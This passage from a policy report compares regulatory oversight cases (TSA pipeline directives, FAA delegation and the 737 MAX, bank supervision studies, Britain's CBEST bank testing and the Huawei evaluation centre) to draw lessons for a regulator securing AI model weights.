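DHS justified the second directive by citing a "continuing active threat" to pipelines. Haste probably explains some of the directive's faults, since TSA relied on existing alerts and did not wait to finish analysing the self-assessments. But haste is a weaker explanation for the decision to prescribe measures at all, because TSA issued the mild first directive 19 days after the attack and the detailed second one after ten weeks. A belief that the danger had passed does not explain why TSA later relaxed the rules, since a year after the revision it said that the threat continued to "evolve and intensify".

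Independent engineers might have caught requirements in the second directive that did not suit industrial equipment, but secrecy kept them from reviewing it. The operators could read it, and they did object. Officials may have had intelligence about a particular attacker that made certain measures urgent. On 20 July 2021, a day after TSA issued the directive, CISA and the FBI published an alert about a Chinese campaign against gas pipelines between 2011 and 2013. Outsiders can't tell whether officials also had newer evidence. TSA later posted the 2024 version on its website, so at least by then it did not think the requirements had to be secret.

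Political pressure best explains the change from voluntary guidelines to compulsory duties. Cantwell, who by 2021 chaired the Senate committee that questioned TSA, was one of the two members of Congress who had requested the 2018 audit, but the guidelines stayed voluntary for more than two years after it. TSA had also added staff by setting up its field team before the attack, and that did not lead to binding rules either. TSA issued binding rules within three weeks of a fuel shortage that millions of voters noticed.

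Expertise explains more about what the rules said. CISA's knowledge made a detailed directive possible, but the directive fit badly because officials didn't know enough about individual pipelines. The 2022 revision is harder to interpret because the operators, who were the best source of technical information, also wanted looser rules. TSA later admitted mistakes, which suggests that the revision corrected real errors, but TSA may also have made concessions that the security problem did not require.

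The theft of a leading AI model could put a government under similar pressure. An agency with few AI engineers could quickly issue a list of defences with help from an intelligence agency. The list would probably suit a developer's office network but might suit the computers that train models less well. An order to install every patch within days, for example, could interrupt a training run that takes months. It would be better to start with an order like TSA's first directive, as long as officials read the companies' answers before writing a second.

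## Aircraft certification: manufacturers' employees doing the regulator's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, writes the safety rules for aircraft designs but lets manufacturers' employees make many of the official findings that a design meets them. This arrangement mostly concerns accidents, not attacks, but it is the best-documented case of delegation because two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX led several teams to examine what the FAA's engineers had known about the aircraft.

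### How a company employee acts for the government

A manufacturer needs a type certificate before airlines can fly a new model. To get one, it must show that the design complies with each airworthiness rule, and the FAA must find that it does. The FAA can authorise a private person, called a designee, to make that finding on its behalf. A Boeing engineer may therefore review a colleague's analysis and approve it for the FAA.

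The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) dates the practice to 1927, when the government appointed private medical examiners. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao appointed the committee's five experts after the crashes to review aircraft certification. Engineers and factory inspectors became designees after a 1938 law, and in 1956 the government began delegating to whole organisations as well. Designees can't grant exemptions, set special conditions for unusual designs or approve unproven technology.

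The FAA created the current system for companies, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005, and Boeing adopted it in 2009. An individual designee has an FAA adviser who supervises and rates their work, whereas under an ODA the FAA authorises a unit inside the company. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing selected the members of its unit under procedures the FAA had approved. An FAA team audited the unit in detail every two years. So some FAA engineers and inspectors became "system managers", who check that a company's process works and do less technical checking themselves.

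The unit also limited direct contact between the company's engineers and the government's. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that a unit member with a problem first had to try to solve it inside Boeing's unit. Members could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

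### Why the FAA wanted the help

The FAA's certification service had about 1,340 staff, compared with 7,500 private designees. From 2013 to 2017, it issued more than 10,000 approvals for new parts and over 4,000 for modifications to existing designs, and monitored the safety of aircraft already in service. The special committee thought that without delegation or many more technical staff, a backlog would have delayed new designs.

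More money would not have solved the whole problem. Certification experts in both the FAA and industry told the committee that engineers who join the regulator gradually lose touch with new technology, while designees work with it every day. They were making the usual argument that companies know their own products best, but they also claimed that working for the government widens the gap in knowledge.

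Congress also wanted delegation. In 1973 Representative Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves", but the system did not change after a review. In laws passed in 2012 and 2018, Congress told the FAA to delegate more. The agency's heavy reliance on designees was therefore partly a political decision.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. These staff had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing and also audit the findings that Boeing made.

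A small office can still be useful if it examines the right things. But the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes to an aircraft were significant, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. Boeing therefore influenced which parts of its work the FAA would examine most closely.

### The flight-control software on the 737 MAX

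The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the nose rose too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose back down. MCAS used data from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

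Much of what outsiders know about Boeing's decisions comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews.

In 2012, Boeing applied to amend the 737's 1967 certificate, so the FAA's review concentrated on what had changed and what those changes affected. The first version of MCAS was for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. Boeing assumed that if it activated by mistake, pilots would treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for. Federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. In a simulator that year, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing had no legal duty to report this. Four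 of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test, and the House staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabiliser automatically. According to the minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function could bring a "greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed with the plan.

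**2015.** Another representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft handled unacceptably when close to a stall at low speed, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

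Boeing did not update its safety assessment for the more powerful version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the company considered high-speed flight the critical case, so it saw no need for a revision when it extended the system to low speeds. Boeing also reasoned that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would correct the aircraft's trim after each. Its certification plans also left out the expansion. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. Important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

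American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) describes a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general showing that Boeing had submitted no certification documents about the redesign. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself. Late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020), which also drew on the inspector general's timeline. In 2016 one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but only inside the company.

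The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. All 189 people on board died. The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the crash, when some of them first got a full picture of how it worked. Boeing was still working on new software when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

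### What went wrong before the delegation, and after it

Boeing had made the main design choices for MCAS before the FAA handed over the final approval, and the FAA's certification engineers had only an incomplete account of them. If the FAA had kept the approval but relied on the same documents, its engineers might have approved a milder system than the one Boeing was building. The Joint Authorities Technical Review still believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That judgement is counterfactual but reasonable, because an FAA engineer who worked closely on MCAS could have asked about the single sensor, as someone at Boeing did.

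That question, and the later warning about repeated activation, show that the people doing the FAA's delegated work had the necessary expertise. They identified the faults that later contributed to both crashes. But they raised them with Boeing, which had a schedule to meet, rather than with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure enough independence.

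Some of the FAA's problems had little to do with what its engineers knew. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including one about lightning protection on the 787. The committee's staff attributed the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing to regulatory capture. Senate Commerce Committee staff later reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the MAX's recertification. Hiring more engineers would not have fixed these problems, because managers could have overruled them too.

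### The case for keeping delegation

The special committee reached a very different conclusion from the House staff. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, that the FAA had chosen its level of involvement appropriately, and that delegation was "an appropriate and effective tool". It rejected the term "self-certification" because designees work under FAA rules and the agency can examine anything they do. It warned that dismantling the delegation system could deprive the FAA of the expertise that certification depends on.

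Its main evidence was aviation's safety record. Deaths on US air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. Canadian and European regulators also delegate, and aviation there is very safe too.

This record is good evidence that a country can delegate a lot of checking and still have safe airlines, but weaker evidence that delegation made them safe, because technology, training and procedures all improved while the FAA was delegating throughout the period. Boeing's current unit dates only from 2009. The American figures also exclude the 346 people who died on the two MAX flights because both airlines were foreign, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

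The special committee also had a narrower remit. It reviewed the process collaboratively and did not investigate the accidents or evaluate the aircraft's systems. Its finding that everyone followed the process is compatible with the House staff's view that the process was inadequate. The Department of Transportation OIG found both that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and that weaknesses in it had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

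The reports also agreed more about delegation than their tone suggests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. The special committee wanted the FAA to deal with undue pressure on designees, clarify when designees could talk to FAA specialists, and train its staff to oversee organisations.

### The 2020 reform law

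Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, and several of its provisions respond to the history of MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system could fail. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it can delegate the findings. It must also approve each member of a manufacturer's unit, and the law prohibits companies from interfering with their work.

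To strengthen the FAA's own expertise, the law authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors, and specialists in software, cybersecurity and human factors (how people interact with machines). The FAA still depended on Congress's annual spending decisions to receive that money. The law also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, as the special committee had recommended.

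New rules took time to change the system. In February 2021 Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), urged the FAA to carry out the law "without delay". Three years later, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation against members, but had not removed them, because managers could still affect members' pay and furlough ranking. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 remain open, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft to deal with new technology in old designs.

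### The door plug and the final inspection

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel filling an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that four bolts had been missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and Boeing had no record of the work.

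This was a manufacturing error, and the 2020 law's changes to design approval were mostly aimed at a different problem. The FAA also had not delegated the final check of this aircraft to Boeing. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had withdrawn Boeing's authority to issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022.

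An official who inspects a finished aircraft can't see everything. By the final inspection, interior panels covered the places where the bolts should have been. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to watch the repair or notice that its paperwork was missing. After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in the factories and limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. Its administrator at the time, Mike Whitaker, told the Senate that the agency had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

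In September 2025, the FAA returned part of the certificate work to Boeing, and the two began issuing certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. This is an old argument for delegation, but it has some force here because an inspector on the factory floor had a better chance of noticing the missing bolts than one examining the finished cabin.

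### Does delegation drain the regulator's skill?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that excessive delegation "has eroded FAA's oversight capabilities". The argument is that engineers learn to judge a design by working through its details. If a company does that work for years, the regulator's engineers get less practice and good ones may leave. Eventually those who remain can no longer tell whether the company is doing the work well.

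Some of this is well established. FAA engineers did not understand the final version of MCAS. Their office was small, and some of its staff were inexperienced. The FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the field most relevant to Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots. Even the special committee acknowledged that delegation had changed the jobs of some FAA staff. In a draft internal FAA survey, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much.

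The claim that the FAA's engineers used to be better at judging such systems and lost the skill through lack of practice is an inference. The Joint Authorities Technical Review came closest to saying this when it found that engineers "may not have had the technical insight, due to lack of involvement". That finding is tentative, and it concerns insight into one aircraft rather than general skill. Even an excellent engineer can't assess a redesign they have never seen. In the earlier numerical illustration, withholding information would lower the regulator's chance of recognising a sham plan however good its staff were.

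Evidence about a single aircraft cannot rule out other causes, such as a shortage of staff or managers who deferred to Boeing. A better test would compare the FAA's engineers before and after Boeing adopted its current unit in 2009, or compare offices that delegate a lot with offices that delegate little. Congress was already citing the government's need for private expertise in 1950, so some of the shortage of expertise came before the modern system. That shortage may have led to delegation, which then made the shortage worse.

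An agency can sometimes take back work it has delegated. The FAA resumed issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX after a decade of the current system, so it had kept or could quickly rebuild enough skill for that task. Taking back the job of approving designs would be much harder. Boeing's unit had about 1,000 engineering members in 2020, roughly 40 for every engineer in the FAA office that oversaw them. The FAA had too few engineers to do all that work, even if none of them had lost any skill.

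The FAA therefore probably lost some skill, but the inquiries provide stronger evidence that it lacked current information about the design. Delegation contributed to this because information had to pass through Boeing's unit before it reached the FAA. Prompt reports of design changes and direct contact with designees would help with that problem even before the agency hired anyone.

An AI regulator that used developers' security staff as designees would run a similar risk. Those staff could probably do routine checks well, such as confirming that former employees no longer have access to model weights. But they would have the same divided loyalties as Boeing's representatives, as would outside auditors whom a developer chose and paid. A developer can also change its systems much faster than Boeing changed MCAS. If it gave an AI agent new access to its internal network after the regulator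 had approved its security plan, the approval would no longer match the system in use. The regulator's engineers would need to hear about such a change before it took effect and know enough to ask what else it affected.

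## Bank supervision: what changes when examiners are lost or leave for industry

The 737 MAX inquiries could not show how much skill the FAA had lost, but economists have better evidence about what happens when bank supervisors leave. In 1983 an office that supervised savings-and-loan associations in five American states lost most of its supervisors within months. The rules stayed the same and other regions kept their staff, so researchers could see how the lenders behaved with little supervision.

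### What examiners do

Bank examiners check whether a bank is sound and obeys the law. Their work once centred on a yearly review of the bank's loans. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) reports that in the early 1990s American supervisors also began to assess how banks manage future risks. Examiners now meet managers often, read internal reports and compare each bank with others they oversee.

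Supervisors give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (least concern) to 5. If they find a problem, they usually send the bank a private demand to fix it. The bank writes a plan, and the supervisors approve it and track progress. If the bank is too slow, the supervisors can issue a public order, fine it, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. Wills proposes this kind of oversight for frontier developers.

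### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

Savings-and-loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and made mostly home loans. In the early 1980s, the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised thrifts in the ninth of twelve districts, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress kept it in Little Rock until their influence faded. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) describes what happened when the office moved to Dallas in September 1983, only a few months after Washington approved the change.

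The office offered its staff little money to relocate, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two field supervisors split the district's almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, a normal load was no more than three thrifts per supervisor. The office's president had warned before the move that supervisory skills were "not routinely available in any job market". A federal order to reduce staff slowed the search for replacements.

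Thrifts also had separate examiners, who worked for a board in Washington. They went through the accounts but had no power to order corrections. The supervisors acted on the examiners' reports, judged the quality of a thrift's loans and managers, and pressed its directors to make changes. Fewer examiners than supervisors left, but the move disrupted the examiners' work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and most of the remaining ones lasted part of a day instead of several days.

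Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the ninth district with federally chartered thrifts elsewhere, from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. Both groups followed the same federal rules, and their risky lending had moved in parallel in the year before the relocation. The estimated effect of losing supervisors is

(change in ninth-district thrifts) − (change in other thrifts).

The main outcome was the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries allowed to do business that the thrift itself could not. Congress had given thrifts more access to these investments in 1980 and 1982, and few managers had experience with them.

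After the move, this share rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere, and by the end of 1985 the difference exceeded 7 points. Ninth-district thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, improved slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts.

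Oil could have produced a similar pattern, since Texas and Louisiana depended on it. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared thrifts in Arkansas with those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Neither state had much oil, yet risky lending still rose more in Arkansas. Leaving out Texas barely changed the main result. Similar commercial banks in the ninth district, which had different supervisors, did not take on extra risk. The office moved because of politics and Dallas's better air connections, not because of anything the thrifts had done, so there is a strong case that losing supervisors caused the extra risk.

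The estimate of how many thrifts failed as a result is rougher. Kandrac and Schlusche used the link between risky assets and failure in other districts to calculate that the extra risk raised the probability of failure by 5 percentage points. That amounts to about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. Twenty-four is 5% of the district's almost 500 thrifts, so the total apparently includes state-chartered thrifts, which the main comparison left out.

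Failures in the district also cost the fund more, by about 30% of the failed thrift's assets. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), attributes this partly to longer delays in closing insolvent thrifts.

The thrifts' legal duties did not change when the supervisors left, but managers now decided for themselves whether a loan was too risky, with little chance that an official would object.

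### Fewer supervisors or less skilled ones?

The ninth district lost people and experience at the same time, so the relocation study cannot separate the effects of the two losses. In fiscal year 1984, trainees made up about twice as large a share of examiners there as in the whole system.

The episode ended after the other eleven districts lent the ninth 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks in early 1986. Staff carried out more than three times as many examinations as in 1985 and sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The district's thrifts stopped increasing their risky investments relative to thrifts elsewhere. The visiting staff had no inside knowledge of these thrifts, so officials can evidently restrain risk without such knowledge. But they had presumably learned the job in their own districts, so they added skill as well as numbers. The study therefore doesn't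 show how well an agency would do if it replaced its experts with the same number of beginners.

Local knowledge seems to help. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) describes a study in which banks relied more on borrowed money after a nearby supervisory office closed. The effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor. The study's explanation is that more distant supervisors pick up less information that isn't in financial statements.

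Hirtle and colleagues examined smaller differences in supervisory attention at larger banks. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, and the largest banks in each get extra attention. A bank of a given size may be among the largest in one district but not in another. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that a district's five largest banks received 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

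Hirtle and colleagues matched the largest banks in each district with similar banks elsewhere. The largest banks, which were supervised more closely, had a 15% to 25% lower share of troubled loans and steadier earnings, but were not less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. This evidence is weaker than that from the relocation study because the largest bank in a district may have advantages, such as loyal customers, that matching misses. The study also measures how many hours supervisors worked but not how good they were.

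Stricter supervision may still have a downside. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that supervisors foresaw most bank failures with high accuracy. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, stricter supervision made banks admit losses sooner and lowered the cost of failures to the insurance fund, but it also reduced lending.

### Two examiners, one bank

The best evidence on skill comes from banks that state and federal examiners visit in turn. A 1994 law set up this rotation for many state-chartered banks, with a visit every 12 or 18 months. The bank doesn't choose who comes next, so a consistent difference in ratings must come mostly from the examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the rotation to compare state and federal examiners. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered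 banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. Federal and state ratings differed most on the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, although this correlation doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures.

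Agarwal and colleagues then examined how the lenient states differed from the rest. States that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave banks ratings closer to those of federal examiners. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Local politics probably mattered more than skill, since state examiners were especially lenient when unemployment was high. Presumably they worried that a tough rating could reduce local jobs and credit.

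This result about staff numbers seems to conflict with the relocation study, perhaps because the two studies looked at very different shortages. The states in the rotation study had working supervisory offices of various sizes, while the ninth district in the relocation study had two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. An agency probably needs a minimum number of staff to visit every institution it oversees. Above that minimum, training and experience may matter more than extra staff. The rotation study also measured examiners' ratings, whereas the relocation study measured what the thrifts did.

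One finding bears on how to fund an AI regulator. State banking departments charge banks fees that rise with their assets, while the federal agencies in the study did not charge for these examinations. State examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger. Dependence on fees could explain this, but so could the fact that large banks employ more local people and are harder to understand.

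### Do officials go easy on a future employer?

Experienced officials are also the ones companies most want to hire. An examiner who hopes for a job at a bank might treat it gently, or might be tough on it to learn more and show their skill. If the first is true, a government should make it harder for officials to leave for industry. If the second is true, doing so would remove a reason to work hard and make officials harder to recruit.

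Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators for *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). Of those who started in 1988, about 88% stayed in regulation for at least three years. Two decades later the figure was 64%. People with more education left sooner, and departures to the private sector rose when the economy was doing well. People who post their CVs may change jobs more often than others, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general trend.

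Lucca and colleagues found that officials moved to the private sector more often around periods of heavy enforcement. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, they should move less often at those times. The researchers suggest that banks may pay for knowledge of the rules. If so, officials could gain from making rules more complicated, which would be a different problem from leniency. The researchers acknowledge that combined figures like these can't rule out favours in particular cases.

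Agarwal and colleagues also found no support for the claim that job prospects make examiners lenient. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter. But the study also treated these moves as a sign of examiners' quality, since banks prefer to hire good people. Some examiners may therefore have sought favour with banks while the greater skill of examiners in these states still made supervision stricter overall, and the data could not separate the two effects.

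*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracked 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. They had worked on 284 court cases about accounting between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% of them later joined private law firms.

Lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the commission had been tougher while in government. If a lawyer's future firm was at the 75th percentile for such defense work instead of the median, the damages in the lawyer's cases were 28% higher. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also more likely.

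However, some results were weaker for such lawyers based in Washington, close to the agency's leaders, and for those who joined firms that employed many of their former colleagues, as one would expect if some firms were hiring for connections. deHaan and colleagues also had no data on investigations that ended without charges, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

These lawyers may have had more reason than bank examiners to be tough, because their future employers could see them at work from the other side of a case. Most of an examiner's findings are confidential, so the bank under examination is often the only private employer that knows how good the examiner is, and it may not like a tough one. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute are in between, since they publish some of their work and developers who might hire them have watched them break safeguards.

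The prospect of a job in industry doesn't seem to make officials more lenient on average. Losing officials still hurts the agency, especially if the most skilled leave first, as the CVs suggest they do. An AI regulator could reasonably accept that many of its engineers will stay only a few years, but it would then need to recruit constantly and keep enough experienced people to train newcomers.

### The push to consolidate American supervision

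*Supervising failing banks* (2026), a February presentation of research on bank failures, describes a recent push to reform and consolidate American bank supervision. Critics have long complained that supervisors overlook risks and act too late. The presentation also cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's 2025 complaint that supervision restricts credit too much.

Consolidation could save money where two agencies examine the same bank, and it might end some of the inconsistency that Agarwal and colleagues found. But a reorganisation can also drive out staff unintentionally, as the move to Dallas did. Experienced examiners can find other work most easily, so they may be the first to leave. A target for total staff would not reveal this loss, because a trainee counts the same as a veteran. The share of examiners with more than five years' experience would be a better measure.

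### Hired attackers at British banks

Computer security is harder to examine than a loan book, because a network can look well protected on paper and still let a skilled intruder in. Since 2014 British financial regulators have used a scheme called CBEST, in which private specialists attack a bank's systems under official oversight. The test is "threat-led", meaning the specialists imitate the attackers most likely to target that bank. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* sets out four phases, which usually take nine to twelve months in total.

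1. **Initiation.** The regulator tells a bank to take part and picks the important services to test. The bank proposes the computer systems behind those services, and the two agree on what the attackers will try to do. A small group of senior staff manages the test and keeps it secret from everyone else at the bank.
2. **Threat intelligence.** One company studies who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it, then writes realistic scenarios.
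3. **Penetration testing.** A second company carries out the scenarios over about 14 weeks. It attacks the systems the bank uses every day, unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. The bank can pause the test if it threatens to disrupt a service.
4. **Closure.** The bank completes a plan to fix what the testers found, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

The bank hires both companies, so taxpayers don't pay for the attack. The companies might go easy on a customer, just as a developer's paid auditor might. The regulators limit this risk in several ways. A bank can choose only companies that the Bank of England has accredited, and those companies must employ people who have passed specialist exams. The regulators also supply draft contract clauses that require the bank to hand over both draft and final reports on request, which makes it harder for the bank to have an embarrassing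 finding removed before officials see it.

The companies must also tell the regulator if they suspect the bank has manipulated the test, for example by warning its security team or keeping a vulnerable system out of scope. Reports to the regulator leave out personal data and details such as network addresses, which makes them less useful to a thief. This partly answers the worry that an AI regulator would become a target by collecting developers' security plans.

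This testing depends on expertise inside the regulator. The Bank of England says the officials on each test include cyber specialists as well as ordinary supervisors. They need to recognise a test that was too narrow or a repair that won't work, though they don't have to be able to break into a bank's systems themselves. Because they see reports from many banks, they can compare one tester's work with another's.

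They also publish the common lessons without naming the banks. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the testers most often imitated highly capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords kept in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did too little to check who was asking for help. The same firms had rated their own threat intelligence above their targets. An attacker who can exploit such basic weaknesses doesn't need a state's best tools, so these tests provide little evidence of whether a bank could stop those tools.

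The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires some financial companies to undergo threat-led testing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the criteria for which companies must take part and the requirements for each stage, from scope to repairs. The rules had to follow an existing European Central Bank framework called TIBER-EU, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation* (2025). The rules also let authorities recognise each other's tests, so a bank in several countries need not repeat them.

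Unlike CBEST, which relies on independent companies, the EU rules allow a company's own staff to act as testers. A&O Shearman's *EU Delegated Regulation on threat-led penetration testing published in OJ* (2025) says the rules include standards for these testers' independence. Internal testers know the systems better, but they work for the people whose mistakes they are looking for.

British regulators probably had reasons besides a lack of skill for leaving the test attacks to outside testers. The National Cyber Security Centre could presumably supply capable attackers, and the regulators knew enough to help develop the testers' exams. Cost is at least as likely a reason, because each test occupies specialists for months. The regulators kept the decisions that need less labour, such as which banks and services to test, who may do the testing and whether the repairs are good enough. American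 nuclear regulators, by contrast, wrote the detailed scenarios for mock attacks themselves until this year.

An AI regulator with a few dozen engineers could run a scheme like CBEST and order a test of the systems that hold a developer's model weights. The intelligence about attackers would be the weakest part, because in CBEST a private company provides it. For tests that imitate foreign states, an intelligence agency would have to contribute to the scenarios, or at least check them, and some testers would need security clearances to read them.

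## Huawei equipment in Britain: state experts inspecting one company's code

British bank regulators leave test attacks to accredited companies. For telecoms equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, the government wanted people with high-level security clearances to examine the products. They began doing so in November 2010 at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the intelligence agency GCHQ vetted the staff and approved their work programme. The staff saw much more of Huawei's internal work than the AI Security Institute sees of any AI developer's.

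### Equipment first, inspectors later

BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, told officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in supplying a major upgrade, and signed a contract with the company in 2005. According to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, officials did not raise the security question with ministers until 2006. A 1984 law gave the government power to intervene, but officials judged that using it would do too much damage to trade, diplomacy and public finances, which would have had to cover compensation to BT.

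At first BT managed the risk itself, with GCHQ's help. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) explains that the centre became necessary only when Huawei won contracts with other British operators. Huawei agreed to pay for the centre because it wanted to show other governments that they could trust the company. But operators did not have to use the centre, and in 2013 only three of the five with Huawei equipment did.

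### Why the inspectors worked for Huawei

The Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. When it learned that Huawei did, it called this a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff, who then numbered 22. GCHQ replied that Huawei's own employees could see its internal database of flaws and put pressure on its engineers in China, whereas outside contractors had little influence. The committee was not convinced. Better engineering would not protect Britain from flaws inserted on purpose, and a comparison with contractors gave little indication of how GCHQ's own staff would fare.

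Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, sided with GCHQ in a December review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (UK Government, 2013). Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made access harder for anyone it did not employ. Taxpayers might also have become liable for losses if GCHQ had put itself between Huawei and its customers.

The state had the relevant expertise and left the centre with Huawei mainly to keep access to the company's code and engineers. Darroch also noted a shortage of people with the skills to fill posts at the centre, at GCHQ and in Whitehall, but this does not explain why Huawei remained the employer, because moving the same 22 people to GCHQ's payroll would have required no new specialists.

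### Who checked the centre

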